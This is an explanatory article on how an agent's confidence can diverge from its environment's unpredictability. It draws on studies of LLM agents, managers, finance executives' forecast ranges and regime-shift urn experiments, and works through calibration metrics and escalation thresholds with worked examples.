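# When an AI agent's confidence does not match how unpredictable its environment is

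## How felt uncertainty and real unpredictability differ

An agent is a person or system that acts in some setting, observes the result and acts again. A manager running a firm is an agent, and so is a program that books flights using a large language model (a system trained to produce text). *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent formally, with the booking program as its example. At each turn the program picks an action, such as asking the customer for a date or querying the airline's database, and receives an observation. It can read the whole conversation, but only the parts of the database that its queries return.

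Felt uncertainty is how unsure an AI agent is. Researchers infer it from the probability the agent states, from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible outputs, or from behaviour, such as how often the agent asks for help. The term does not imply that software is conscious. Environmental unpredictability is how hard outcomes in the agent's environment are to predict, regardless of what the agent believes about them.

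In *Distinguishing unpredictability from uncertainty in entrepreneurial action theory*, Angus, Packard and Clark (2023) argue that an entrepreneur can be highly certain in a market that nobody can forecast, or full of doubt in one that hardly changes. They found that felt uncertainty and real unpredictability were empirically distinct among mobile app developers. On their account, people act on their own uncertainty, while the market's real unpredictability directly affects the results.

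### Noise and volatility

Noise is random variation in outcomes while the rules that produce them stay the same. Volatility is how often those rules change. Farkas, Baptista and colleagues (2024), in *Specifying the timescale of early life unpredictability*, illustrate both with the journey to work. Daily variation in traffic is noise, because it makes the drive longer or shorter without changing the average. Roadworks that close the usual road are an example of volatility, because they change the average.

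A commuter who expects a 30-minute drive and takes 50 minutes cannot tell from that one drive whether traffic was bad that day or the route has permanently changed. The commuter should barely revise the estimate after one day of bad traffic, but the old estimate is nearly useless if a road on the route has closed.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, make this exact with the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through imperfect observations. The agent corrects its estimate by a fraction of each surprise, and that fraction, the learning rate, is

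(w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the agent's present uncertainty about the true value, v the volatility and s the noise (their word for it is stochasticity), all expressed as variances. Take w = 20, v = 20 and s = 160. The learning rate is 40/200, or 0.2, so a drive that runs 20 minutes over moves the estimate from 30 minutes to 34. With v = 120 and s = 60 the rate is 0.7, and the same drive moves the estimate to 44.

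An agent can tell volatility from noise only by observing a series of outcomes. Volatility makes consecutive outcomes similar, since a closed road slows tomorrow's drive as well as today's, while noise makes them less alike. Piray and Daw argue that an agent that is poor at recognizing noise will tend to mistake it for change, and that one that is poor at recognizing volatility will attribute real changes to chance.

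### What an agent can still find out

Machine learning has another distinction, based on whether the agent could learn more. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in what is being predicted, and on the usual definition no amount of data removes it. A commuter can check a traffic report to find out whether a bridge is open, but not whether a lorry will break down on it in ten minutes. Noise mostly produces aleatoric uncertainty, while volatility keeps producing epistemic uncertainty because what the agent has learned goes out of date.

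Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to tell apart when an agent can ask follow-up questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not name a country. The uncertainty can defensibly be called aleatoric, because the agent cannot determine the date from the question alone, or epistemic, because one follow-up question would settle it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tools in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. An unreliable data service adds noise when the agent queries it, but the agent can repeat the query or check another source. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes versions of a shopping task and a household task in which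 half the instructions deliberately leave something out, so the agent has to notice the gap and ask.

Whether an agent can reduce its uncertainty depends on which data it can get, not on the uncertainty alone. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a simple example. All the agent's data come from one place, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. The agent must predict the outcome in another place, where it equals a hidden value, 0 or 1, that has no bearing on the flips. A million more flips would teach the agent nothing about the hidden value, but a single observation from the other place would reveal it. When an agent is deciding whether to ask for help, it is therefore useful to consider whether anyone or anything within reach could settle the question, and how much time or effort that would take.

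### Confident or hesitant, stable or volatile

An agent can be confident or hesitant, and its environment can be stable or volatile, which gives four combinations. Confidence in a volatile environment and hesitation in a stable one can each be correct, even though they may look like errors at first.

| | Stable setting | Volatile setting |
|---|---|---|
| Confident agent | Justified if it has mastered the task; mistaken if the task is harder than it seems | Justified if its method survives the changes; mistaken if the method depends on rules that may have lapsed |
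| Hesitant agent | Justified if the task is hard or the outcomes noisy; mistaken if it already knows what to do | Justified if the changes threaten its method; mistaken if they do not |

A traveller who leaves three hours early for a half-hour drive can be nearly certain of catching the flight, even if the roads often close. That confidence comes from the plan, which allows for delays. The odds on a fair die never change, but anyone who has to name the next roll should still expect to be wrong five times in six.

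An agent is at fault when its confidence differs from its true chance of success, or when its belief about how fast things change differs from the true rate. Knowing how unpredictable the setting is and how uncertain the agent feels is not enough to find either fault. Each needs a separate test. The first compares the agent's stated chances of success with how often it succeeded. The second compares the rate of change the agent reports, or the rate its learning implies, with a record of when the rules changed. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the traveller who leaves early may be right about the chance of catching the flight but wrongly believe that roads never close, which does no harm until the traveller starts leaving later.

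### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. An agent can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to tell which answers are wrong.

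The table below compares that system with two others. All three agents are invented. They attempt the same ten tasks and succeed on the same six.

| | Flat agent | Sorting agent | Inflated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on tasks 1–5 (four succeed) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Confidence on tasks 6–10 (two succeed) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
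| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The inflated agent states a confidence of 0.95 when its success rate is 0.80, and 0.55 when its success rate is 0.40, so its ECE is 0.15. The flat agent has an ECE of zero, the best possible score. ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best.

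AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, a limit that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses. Raising every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged, which is why the inflated agent has the same AUROC as the sorting agent.

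The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. A decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy gives the components of each score in the table. Every agent starts from 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), which reflects the mix of successes and failures in the tasks. Telling the easier tasks from the harder ones lowers the score by 0.04. The inflated agent does this, but its miscalibration adds 0.0225, the square of 0.15. Its final score of 0.2225 is still better than the flat agent's 0.24, even though the flat agent is perfectly calibrated.

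The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to misstate what they thought. His version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of those ten occasions, and forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. A forecaster with no skill can do no better than state the average rate, but Brier argued that one with any skill should depart from it.

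### When to ask

Escalation, also called deferral in the research literature, means handing a decision to a person or a more reliable system. The escalation threshold is the confidence below which an agent asks instead of acting. The right threshold depends on two kinds of loss.

Suppose that asking costs c, an error costs L, c is smaller than L, and the helper is always right. An agent whose chance of success is p expects to lose (1 − p) × L if it acts and c if it asks. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than c, or, rearranged, when

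p > 1 − c/L

With c = 5 and L = 100, the threshold is 0.95. This follows from Chow's rule, which requires knowing only whether the true probability exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on the moderation of online content, calculates the cost of human review as the time it takes multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate. At $30 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1. If an error that slips through costs $20, the threshold is again 0.95.

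An agent can overestimate or underestimate its own chance of success. One agent states 0.97 when its true chance is 0.70, perhaps because 0.97 was accurate before conditions changed. It acts, with an expected loss of 30, when asking would have meant a loss of 5. Another states 0.80 when its true chance is 0.99. It asks, and loses 5 to avoid an expected loss of 1. The overconfident mistake wastes 25 and the hesitant one 4, so with these numbers a single case of overconfidence does far more damage. But seven needless requests waste 28, which means an agent that often hesitates can lose more in total than one that is occasionally overconfident.

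DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that an agent whose confidence is off by a constant amount behaves as though its threshold had moved by the same amount in the opposite direction. Expected loss rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. Moving the threshold back does not always correct the problem, because the errors may not be constant. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data.

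Discrimination also affects these decisions. In the ten-task example, c = 30 and L = 100 give a threshold of 0.70. The flat agent, whose confidence is always 0.60, asks about all ten tasks and loses 300. The sorting agent acts on the first five tasks, losing 100 from one failure, and asks about the other five, losing 150, for a total of 250. If c rises to 50, the threshold falls to 0.50. The flat agent then acts on every task and loses 400, while the sorting agent makes the same choices as before and loses 350. A threshold is meant to separate tasks to ask about from tasks to act on, but the flat agent treats all ten the same whatever the value of c. The inflated agent matches the sorting agent at the 0.70 threshold. At 0.50, its confidence of 0.55 on the harder tasks exceeds the threshold, so it acts on those too and loses 400.

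Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for language models on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, which had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above. If such a model asks a person whenever it withholds an answer, most of its requests may be about answers it had right.

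How often an agent asks is also a poor guide to its confidence, since a cautious agent may ask even when it expects to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated caution from confidence in eight language models. They first told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and plotted how often it escalated at each level of accuracy. Then they withheld that information and used the curve to find the accuracy that matched the model's new escalation rate. This implied estimate of the model's own accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Mixtral 8x7B's implied accuracy was 97%, well above the truth, yet it was so cautious that its fitted curve had it escalating more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but only because its errors in individual conditions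 cancelled out. They ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

If the helper is right only with probability q, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q) × L, and the agent should act when p exceeds q − c/L. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a small model that can hand over to a larger one. With q = 0.90 and the earlier values of c and L, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.85. An agent with a true chance of 0.88 should then act, because its expected loss is 12, compared with 15 for asking. Shaikh assumes that the helper's reliability is unrelated to the signs of trouble the agent sees. If the same cases are hard for both the agent and the helper, q is lowest when those signs are strongest, and using an average q will make the agent ask too often. Shaikh also assumes that a helper is free to answer,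 which is doubtful when many agents ask at once.

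## Managers' sense of their markets compared with the record

Organisational researchers compared people's beliefs about change with records of change long before anyone could ask a language model for its confidence. In the 1960s they wanted to know whether a firm in an uncertain market needs a different structure from one in a steady market, so they had to measure uncertainty. Lawrence and Lorsch (1967) used a questionnaire to ask managers how clear their information was, how well they understood cause and effect in their field, and how long they waited to learn whether a decision had worked. Duncan (1972) also relied on decision makers' perceptions.

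Such answers measure how uncertain managers feel, which reflects the environment's unpredictability only if managers perceive it accurately. Tosi, Aldag and Storey (1973) tested whether they do by comparing answers to the Lawrence and Lorsch questionnaire with volatility calculated from past records. They found a "low and inconsistent correlation", as quoted by Borisov and Lueg (2012) in *Are you sure about what you mean by ‘uncertainty’?*, meaning that the answers had only a weak and inconsistent tendency to rise or fall with volatility. Snyder and Glueck (1982) used industry analysts instead of managers and found that their ratings did rise with the same volatility measures across six industries, so the records probably captured something real.

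The records are also an imperfect measure of unpredictability. Tosi and his coauthors measured how far yearly figures were from their average, so steady growth counted as volatility. Suppose one firm's sales over five years are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and another's are 300, 100, 500, 200 and 400. Both have the same average and spread, but only the first firm's next year is easy to forecast. Dess and Beard (1984) instead measured the spread around a trend line, which gives the first firm a score of zero. Their measure still doesn't separate noise from real changes in how the market works.

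### What a manager can be unsure about

Milliken (1987) blamed some of the confusion on researchers who treated perceived uncertainty as one thing. She divided it into state uncertainty (what will happen in the environment), effect uncertainty (how that will affect the firm) and response uncertainty (what the firm can do about it and what would result).

Suppose a new law bans plastic bread bags from 1 January. A bakery knows the rule and the date, so its state uncertainty is low. Its effect uncertainty is also low, because it has sold unbagged bread before and knows it will lose about a tenth of its sales. But its response uncertainty is high, because it has no idea whether a paper bag can keep bread fresh or whether customers would pay for one.

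Ten years of sales figures bear at most on state uncertainty, not on effect or response uncertainty. Milliken argued that even the link to state uncertainty is loose, because fast change creates no uncertainty if people can predict it. A low correlation between managers' reported uncertainty and market volatility therefore does not prove that the managers answered badly. In *Measuring State, Effect, and Response Uncertainty*, Ashill and Jobber (2009) built a separate questionnaire scale for each of the three types and found that managers distinguish between them.

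The distinction also affects what kind of help is useful. The bakery needs advice about packaging, or someone with the authority to try an expensive option. A better forecast of the law would not help it.

### Why answers and records disagree

One explanation is that managers misperceive their surroundings. In *Objective environmental conditions and perceived environmental uncertainty*, Weiss and Wittmann (2018) suggest that managers notice only part of what goes on, interpret it through existing habits of thought, and later recall it imperfectly, more so under stress. They base this framework on psychology and do not test how large the errors are.

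Managers' reports and archival records may also describe different things. Boyd, Dess and Rasheed (1993), in *Divergence Between Archival and Perceptual Measures of the Environment*, pointed to the level of analysis and to the filters through which information reaches a manager. For example, the head of a division that sells spare parts under long contracts can truthfully report stable conditions while the industry's total sales fluctuate sharply.

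The mismatch between managers' perceptions and the record may instead come from the questionnaire. Buchko (1994), in *Conceptualization and Measurement of Environmental Uncertainty*, examined a widely used scale and found that managers' answers were consistent across its items, but their scores were not stable enough when they took it again. Scores this unstable cannot agree closely with any record.

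Doty, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2006), in *Divergence Between Informant and Archival Measures of the Environment*, tested these explanations against each other. They found that perceived uncertainty and perceived variation were distinct even when both came from the same respondent. A manager can believe that a market changes a great deal and still feel able to predict it, so part of the divergence between managers' reports and the record is not a mistake. But managers' individual characteristics still influenced how much variation they reported after the researchers allowed for differences between organisations, so the researchers concluded that they could not rule out perceptual bias.

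Borisov and Lueg checked whether the treatment of trends was to blame. They surveyed the 110 largest listed German companies and received 60 replies, only five of them from executive board members. They asked whether demand and competitors' actions were easy to predict, and whether technology and products changed slowly. The researchers used annual reports to calculate ten-year variation in sales, operating profit and four other quantities. The answers correlated at 0.37 with variation in sales, which therefore accounted for about 14% of the differences between answers. Other correlations were as low as 0.05.

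When the trend was removed, the correlation rose for only two of the six quantities, which suggests that predictable growth had not masked a stronger relationship. It fell from 0.37 to 0.33 for sales and from 0.28 to 0.05 for operating profit. With 60 companies, the smaller differences may be due to chance. The wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed, since half of its items concern the pace of change rather than its predictability. A manager in a fast-growing industry could truthfully report rapid change, and removing the growth from the record would then make the record agree less with that report.

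Whether the gap harms firms is less clear. In 1985 Bourgeois compared perceived uncertainty, industry volatility and economic performance in 20 firms, and suggested that trying to avoid the environment's true uncertainty may be harmful. *The Assessment of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty and Economic Performance* (1990) looked at American airlines and makers of shipping containers and found very limited support for the idea that assessing uncertainty accurately improves performance. Both studies are small, and many other things affect a firm's performance.

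### App developers

Angus, Packard and Clark treat felt uncertainty and unpredictability as separate things, so they see no reason to expect the two to match closely. For *Distinguishing unpredictability from uncertainty in entrepreneurial action theory*, they collected data in June 2015 on all 9,993 apps in Google Play's lists of top new apps and followed them every week for a year. They also emailed a survey to the developers, and 946 completed it. After they excluded apps without an English description, they had 845 apps and 32,934 weekly observations. These apps were newer and had better reviews than those of developers who did not reply.

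They measured unpredictability in two ways, both based on the words in an app's description. A program compared those words with the descriptions of other apps in the same category and picked the ten most similar apps by other developers. The first measure, volatility, is the natural logarithm of the difference in downloads between the most and least successful of those ten. If those two apps have 1 million and 1,000 downloads, volatility is 13.8, and if they have 10,000 and 1,000, it is 9.1. The second measure, novelty, is higher when the app's description shares fewer words with the descriptions of the same ten apps.

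The measure of felt uncertainty combined two survey questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Developers rated how different they believed their app was from other products and how innovative customers would call it. The combined score's correlation was 0.00 with the gap in downloads and 0.04 with novelty.

Neither question measured developers' doubt, since a developer can consider an app unlike anything else and be certain that it will sell. The gap in downloads does not show how often the market's rules change, because it compares rival apps at a single moment. The safest reading is that developers' views of their own originality had almost nothing to do with how distinctive their descriptions were. They did have some sense of their prospects. Their forecasts of downloads after three months correlated at 0.64 with the downloads the apps eventually reached, although some developers had already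 seen several weeks of results when they answered.

Before launch, developers who felt more uncertain did more planning and testing. A developer one standard deviation above the average in felt uncertainty had a 43% chance of having written at least part of a business plan, compared with 32% for someone one standard deviation below. The more uncertain developer also tested the app on 7.4 people instead of 4.8. Neither measure of unpredictability had a significant effect on planning or testing, though a further analysis linked unpredictability to the hours developers spent researching competitors. After launch, felt uncertainty did not predict how often developers updated their apps.

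The other half of the theory, that unpredictability drives outcomes, has weaker support. When the gap between rivals' downloads was one standard deviation wider, the app itself had about 24% more downloads. Angus and colleagues explain that a wide gap means at least one similar app was a hit, which shows that demand exists, while a narrow gap usually means that every similar app failed. But when developers' own sense of uncertainty was one standard deviation higher, their apps had about 25% fewer downloads. Doubtful developers may have made worse apps, or unusual apps may be harder to sell. The data cannot separate these explanations because the measure of doubt is really a measure of perceived originality.

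They also predicted that flexible actions, such as testing and updating, would pay off most where unpredictability is high. Major updates did help more where rivals' downloads varied widely (a coefficient of 0.275) than where they varied little (0.065). But on the novelty measure, updates helped familiar apps (0.178) more than novel ones (0.035). Testing before launch paid off when rivals' downloads varied little, contrary to the prediction. The paper counts testing as a success on the novelty measure because its effect was significant only for novel apps, but the two coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.025 and 0.023.

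How developers responded to their uncertainty may matter more than whether it was accurate. Uncertain developers wrote more business plans, which had no detectable effect on downloads. Updates raised downloads, but uncertain developers released no more of them than confident ones.

### Finance chiefs' forecast ranges

Questionnaire scores have no natural unit, so a correlation can show that the scores don't track the record, but not whether managers are overconfident or underconfident. Forecast ranges can show which, because we can count how many outcomes fall inside them.

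Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, analysed 40 quarterly surveys of finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, from June 2001 to March 2011. Each executive forecast the coming year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They gave an expected return, a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range, so 80% of the outcomes would fall inside it if the executives were calibrated.

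Of the 13,346 forecasts, 36.3% did. The researchers also sorted the quarters by the VIX, an index of the market swings implied by stock option prices.

| Quarters | Return below the range | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecasts would give | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All quarters | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| VIX below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
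| VIX above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The executives' ranges for yearly returns were 14.5 percentage points wide on average. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80% of actual yearly returns spanned 42.2 points, and only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that. The width of the ranges was a bigger problem than their centre. In a longer run of the same survey, the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%.

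Narrow ranges would lead an executive to act when asking would be wiser. Under a rule that calls for a second opinion whenever the chance of losing more than 10% is above 1 in 10, the average executive would never ask, because they saw a 1-in-10 chance of losing more than 2.7%. Historically, the loss with that chance of being exceeded was 13.4%, so the rule should usually trigger a request.

The executives responded to turbulence, but too little. When the VIX rose by one standard deviation, or 9.4 points, their ranges widened by 2.2 points, about 15%. Ben-David and colleagues divide ranges by 2.65 to convert them into standard deviations, so if the higher VIX held for the whole year, the ranges should have widened by about 25 points. Turbulence often fades within months, so the right increase is less than 25 points, but 2.2 is still far too small. Laboratory subjects also tend to react too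 little to differences in how fast things change.

As the VIX rose, executives widened their ranges almost entirely by lowering their worst case. They treated turbulence as a risk of losses only, and in turbulent quarters the return exceeded their best case 36.2% of the time.

The 13,346 forecasts provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only 40 outcomes. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and the one-year periods overlapped. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for this and estimated a standard error of 7.8 percentage points, which still puts the hit rate more than five standard errors below 80%. Only 5% to 8% of the people approached answered each survey, but the researchers found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to reply. Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki also found a hit rate of 36.3% among Japanese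 chief executives.

Some misses were arguably not the forecasters' fault. None of the 280 finance chiefs who answered in early 2008 gave a range that included the following year's fall of 47.2%, and few people foresaw the financial crisis. But the crisis cannot explain a hit rate of 59.1% in the calmest years of the survey. Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain it either. The researchers asked executives how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. The answer is 20, and 54% came within a year of it, but those who did badly did not give narrower ranges than the rest.

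The executives were just as sure about their own companies. In one survey, their ranges for the return on their firms' investments implied a standard deviation of 5.3%, while the standard deviation of returns on capital at public companies was 36.5%. Those who gave the narrowest ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects. Firms whose finance chiefs were one standard deviation more overconfident about long-term returns invested 0.6 percentage points more of their assets each year, against an average of 8.7%. Firms whose finance chiefs were more overconfident about the coming year had debt 1.3 percentage points higher, against an average of 22.5% of assets. These differences are modest, and Ben-David and colleagues do not claim that overconfidence caused them. More is at stake when a company bets directly on its forecasts, as Zillow did when it bought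 houses.

### Whether executives learn from misses

Forecasters should learn to widen their ranges when outcomes fall outside them. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey data and followed more than 2,800 individual executives across 14,800 forecasts. Overall, 31.5% of returns fell inside the executives' ranges, but only 24.0% did in the surveys after the first study ended.

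Executives widened their ranges after a miss, but only by 2.0 points on average, from a starting width of 12.3. At that rate, an executive would need about 14 misses to reach the historical range, which was 40.6 points in this longer dataset. The adjustments also shrank, from 3.0 points after the first miss to an estimated zero by the ninth. The quarter of executives with the worst initial calibration widened their ranges by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the quarter with the best.

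Boutros and colleagues show that this pattern can arise without stubbornness or vanity. In their model, a forecaster starts with a belief about how widely returns vary and updates it each year using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each new return makes the belief firmer, so later surprises change it less. Someone who starts with a firm belief that the market is calm will correct it very slowly. The learning rate in Piray and Daw's formula shrinks in the same way when an agent assumes the rules never change.

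The model explains why the executives learned slowly, but not why they made the error in the first place. They could look up the stock market's history at any time, and Boutros and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why the ranges started out so narrow.

### What applies to software agents

The test that the finance chiefs failed works on any program that can state a range or a probability. A developer logs the agent's forecasts, counts how many outcomes fall inside the stated ranges, and splits the count by a measure of turbulence that does not come from the agent. The split is essential because testing the agent only in calm conditions would give too favourable a result.

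Some of the explanations for managers' errors do not carry over to AI agents. An agent has no career to protect and no obvious counterpart to the stress that Weiss and Wittmann describe. Measurement is also easier. A developer can ask an agent the same question hundreds of times to see whether its answers are stable, a check that Buchko's scale failed with managers. The developer can also ask about the exact task in the log, whereas a manager's view of one division may be compared with figures for a whole industry.

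AI agents, like managers, can all be wrong at once, and this risk is perhaps greater for agents. The 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 at least had different careers and sources of information, but a thousand copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement about a forecast is weak evidence that it is right.

An executive whose range misses the actual outcome widens the next one a little, but a language model whose parameters stay fixed after release does not adjust unless someone retrains it or includes its past errors in its input. However, a developer can correct the model's ranges by multiplying their widths by some factor before anything acts on them, which nobody can do to an executive's beliefs.

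The survey figures show why widening every range by one fixed factor would not be enough. If forecast errors followed a bell curve centred on the forecast, which was only roughly true of the executives, their ranges would have needed to be about 1.9 times as wide to contain 80% of outcomes in the quarters with a low VIX, and about 4.4 times as wide in the quarters with a high one. A developer who applied the factor of 1.9 everywhere would reach 80% in the calm quarters but only about 41% in the turbulent ones. A correction that works in both has to depend on how turbulent conditions are at the time, so the agent or its developer must be able to recognise when they have changed.

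## People and language models judging whether the rules have changed

Laboratory experiments are better than markets for studying how well people recognise a change in conditions. The experimenter sets the probability of a change, so they can calculate the right answer and compare it with what people say. In a market, nobody can say afterwards exactly how likely the change was.

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) opens with two companies that misjudged whether their industry was changing. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn mistook a real change for noise when it dismissed the surge in mountain bikes as a fad and was slow to build one. Xerox made the opposite mistake in the late 1980s. It saw Japanese semiconductor makers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method and shifted its own resources to follow them, but the industry never made the change. Anecdotes like these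 cannot show when each mistake is more likely, so Massey and Wu ran experiments.

### The red and blue urns

A computer starts each round with a red urn, which contains mostly red balls. Before every draw, including the first, it has a fixed chance of switching to a blue urn, which contains mostly blue balls. Once it switches, it keeps drawing from the blue urn until the round ends. The participant sees the balls but not the urn, and after each ball states the probability that the computer has switched.

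In this task, the switch probability is the volatility, and the mix of balls determines the noise. A blue ball is weak evidence of a switch to the blue urn when the urns are 60/40 (60% red balls in the red urn, 60% blue in the blue one), but strong evidence when they are 90/10. The experimenters explained the process and kept both the switch probability and the mix on the screen throughout the round, so participants did not have to work them out.

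Bayes' rule then gives the right answer. The table works it out for a round in which the first ball is blue.

| | Stable and noisy: 2% switch chance, 60/40 urns | Unstable and precise: 10% switch chance, 90/10 urns |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, and the ball is blue | 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Not switched, but the ball is blue | 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Chance of a switch, given a blue ball | 0.012 / 0.404, about 3% | 0.09 / 0.18 = 50% |
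| Chance of a switch after a second blue ball | about 7% | about 92% |

Someone who answers 20% after the first ball in both settings overreacts by 17 points in the stable, noisy setting and underreacts by 30 points in the unstable, precise one. An escalation threshold cannot help this person, because they will call a supervisor in both settings or in neither. The flat agent in the ten-task example had the same problem.

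### System neglect

Massey and Wu proposed that people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them. They call this "system neglect". Someone who answered 20% in both settings would be neglecting the system completely. Massey and Wu expected people to adjust to the switch probability and the mix of balls, but not enough.

The idea comes from Griffin and Tversky's 1992 work on how people weigh evidence. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, but you don't know which side. The strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. So 32 heads in 60 flips, a difference of four, is stronger evidence that the coin favours heads than four heads in five flips, a difference of three. The 60 flips seem like almost no evidence because people focus on the proportion of heads and give too little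 weight to the number of flips. In the urn task, people similarly focus on the balls and pay less attention to the switch probability.

Massey and Wu state two limits to the hypothesis. First, it predicts only relative errors. People should lean more towards overreaction in stable, noisy settings than in unstable, precise ones, but they could underreact or overreact in every setting and still fit the prediction. Second, it covers only signs of change, which in this task are blue balls. For red balls, which suggest that nothing has changed, Massey and Wu instead expected the most underreaction in unstable settings with noisy signals.

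### What participants did

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each played 18 rounds of ten draws. The 12 settings combined switch probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% with 60/40, 75/25 and 90/10 urns. Payment depended on the squared error of each answer, as in the Brier score, so honest answers paid best. Massey and Wu judged each reaction by comparing the change in a participant's stated probability with the change that Bayes' rule required, starting from that participant's previous answer. Someone with a bad estimate could therefore still react correctly to the next ball.

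Participants underreacted to blue balls in 11 of the 12 settings. In the most unstable and precise setting, a blue ball should have raised their estimate by 23.1 points but raised it by only 11.6. In the most stable and noisy setting, it should have added 5.6 points but added only 2.2. The shortfall was larger in the unstable setting, as the hypothesis predicts, but participants made 50% of the correct change there and only 39% in the stable setting, so the raw figures are weaker support than the shortfall alone suggests. Massey and Wu found better support by fitting a version of Bayes' rule to the answers, with adjustable sensitivity to the switch probability and to the precision of the signals. According to this model, participants treated a switch probability of 2% as if it were about 3.4%, and one of 20% as if it were 10%.

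The second experiment avoids the problem of points and shares because Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls for which the right answer was nearly the same in every setting. For example, three reds followed by three blues imply a 41% chance of a switch when the switch probability is 5% and the urns are 60/40. Red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies the same 41% when the switch probability is 15% and the urns are 80/20. A participant who gave enough weight to the setting would answer 41% both times. The 32 participants tended to give higher answers in stable, noisy settings, where the sequence looked like a switch, than in unstable, precise ones. The difference was in the predicted direction in 23 of 27 comparisons between settings, and 29 of the 32 participants showed the pattern in most of their own comparisons.

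This also counts against the explanation that people make random errors. When the right answer is close to 100%, an error can only be too low, which looks like underreaction. Here the right answers were all between about 38% and 62%, so errors could be too high or too low.

In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for Bayes' rule. This time they overreacted overall, changing their prediction 16.1% of the time when they should have changed it 11.3% of the time. An ideal player predicts blue as soon as the blue urn is the more likely one. Participants in the most stable and noisy setting first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was 11% on average, but in the most unstable and precise setting they waited until it was 90%.

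Overall, people were too slow when they stated probabilities in the first experiment and too quick when they made choices in the third. Massey and Wu suggest that people revising a probability start from their last answer and move too little, whereas people choosing between red and blue can only switch from one to the other. The same may be true of software agents, so a developer who uses an agent's stated probabilities to judge how uncertain it is should not assume that its behaviour will show the same bias.

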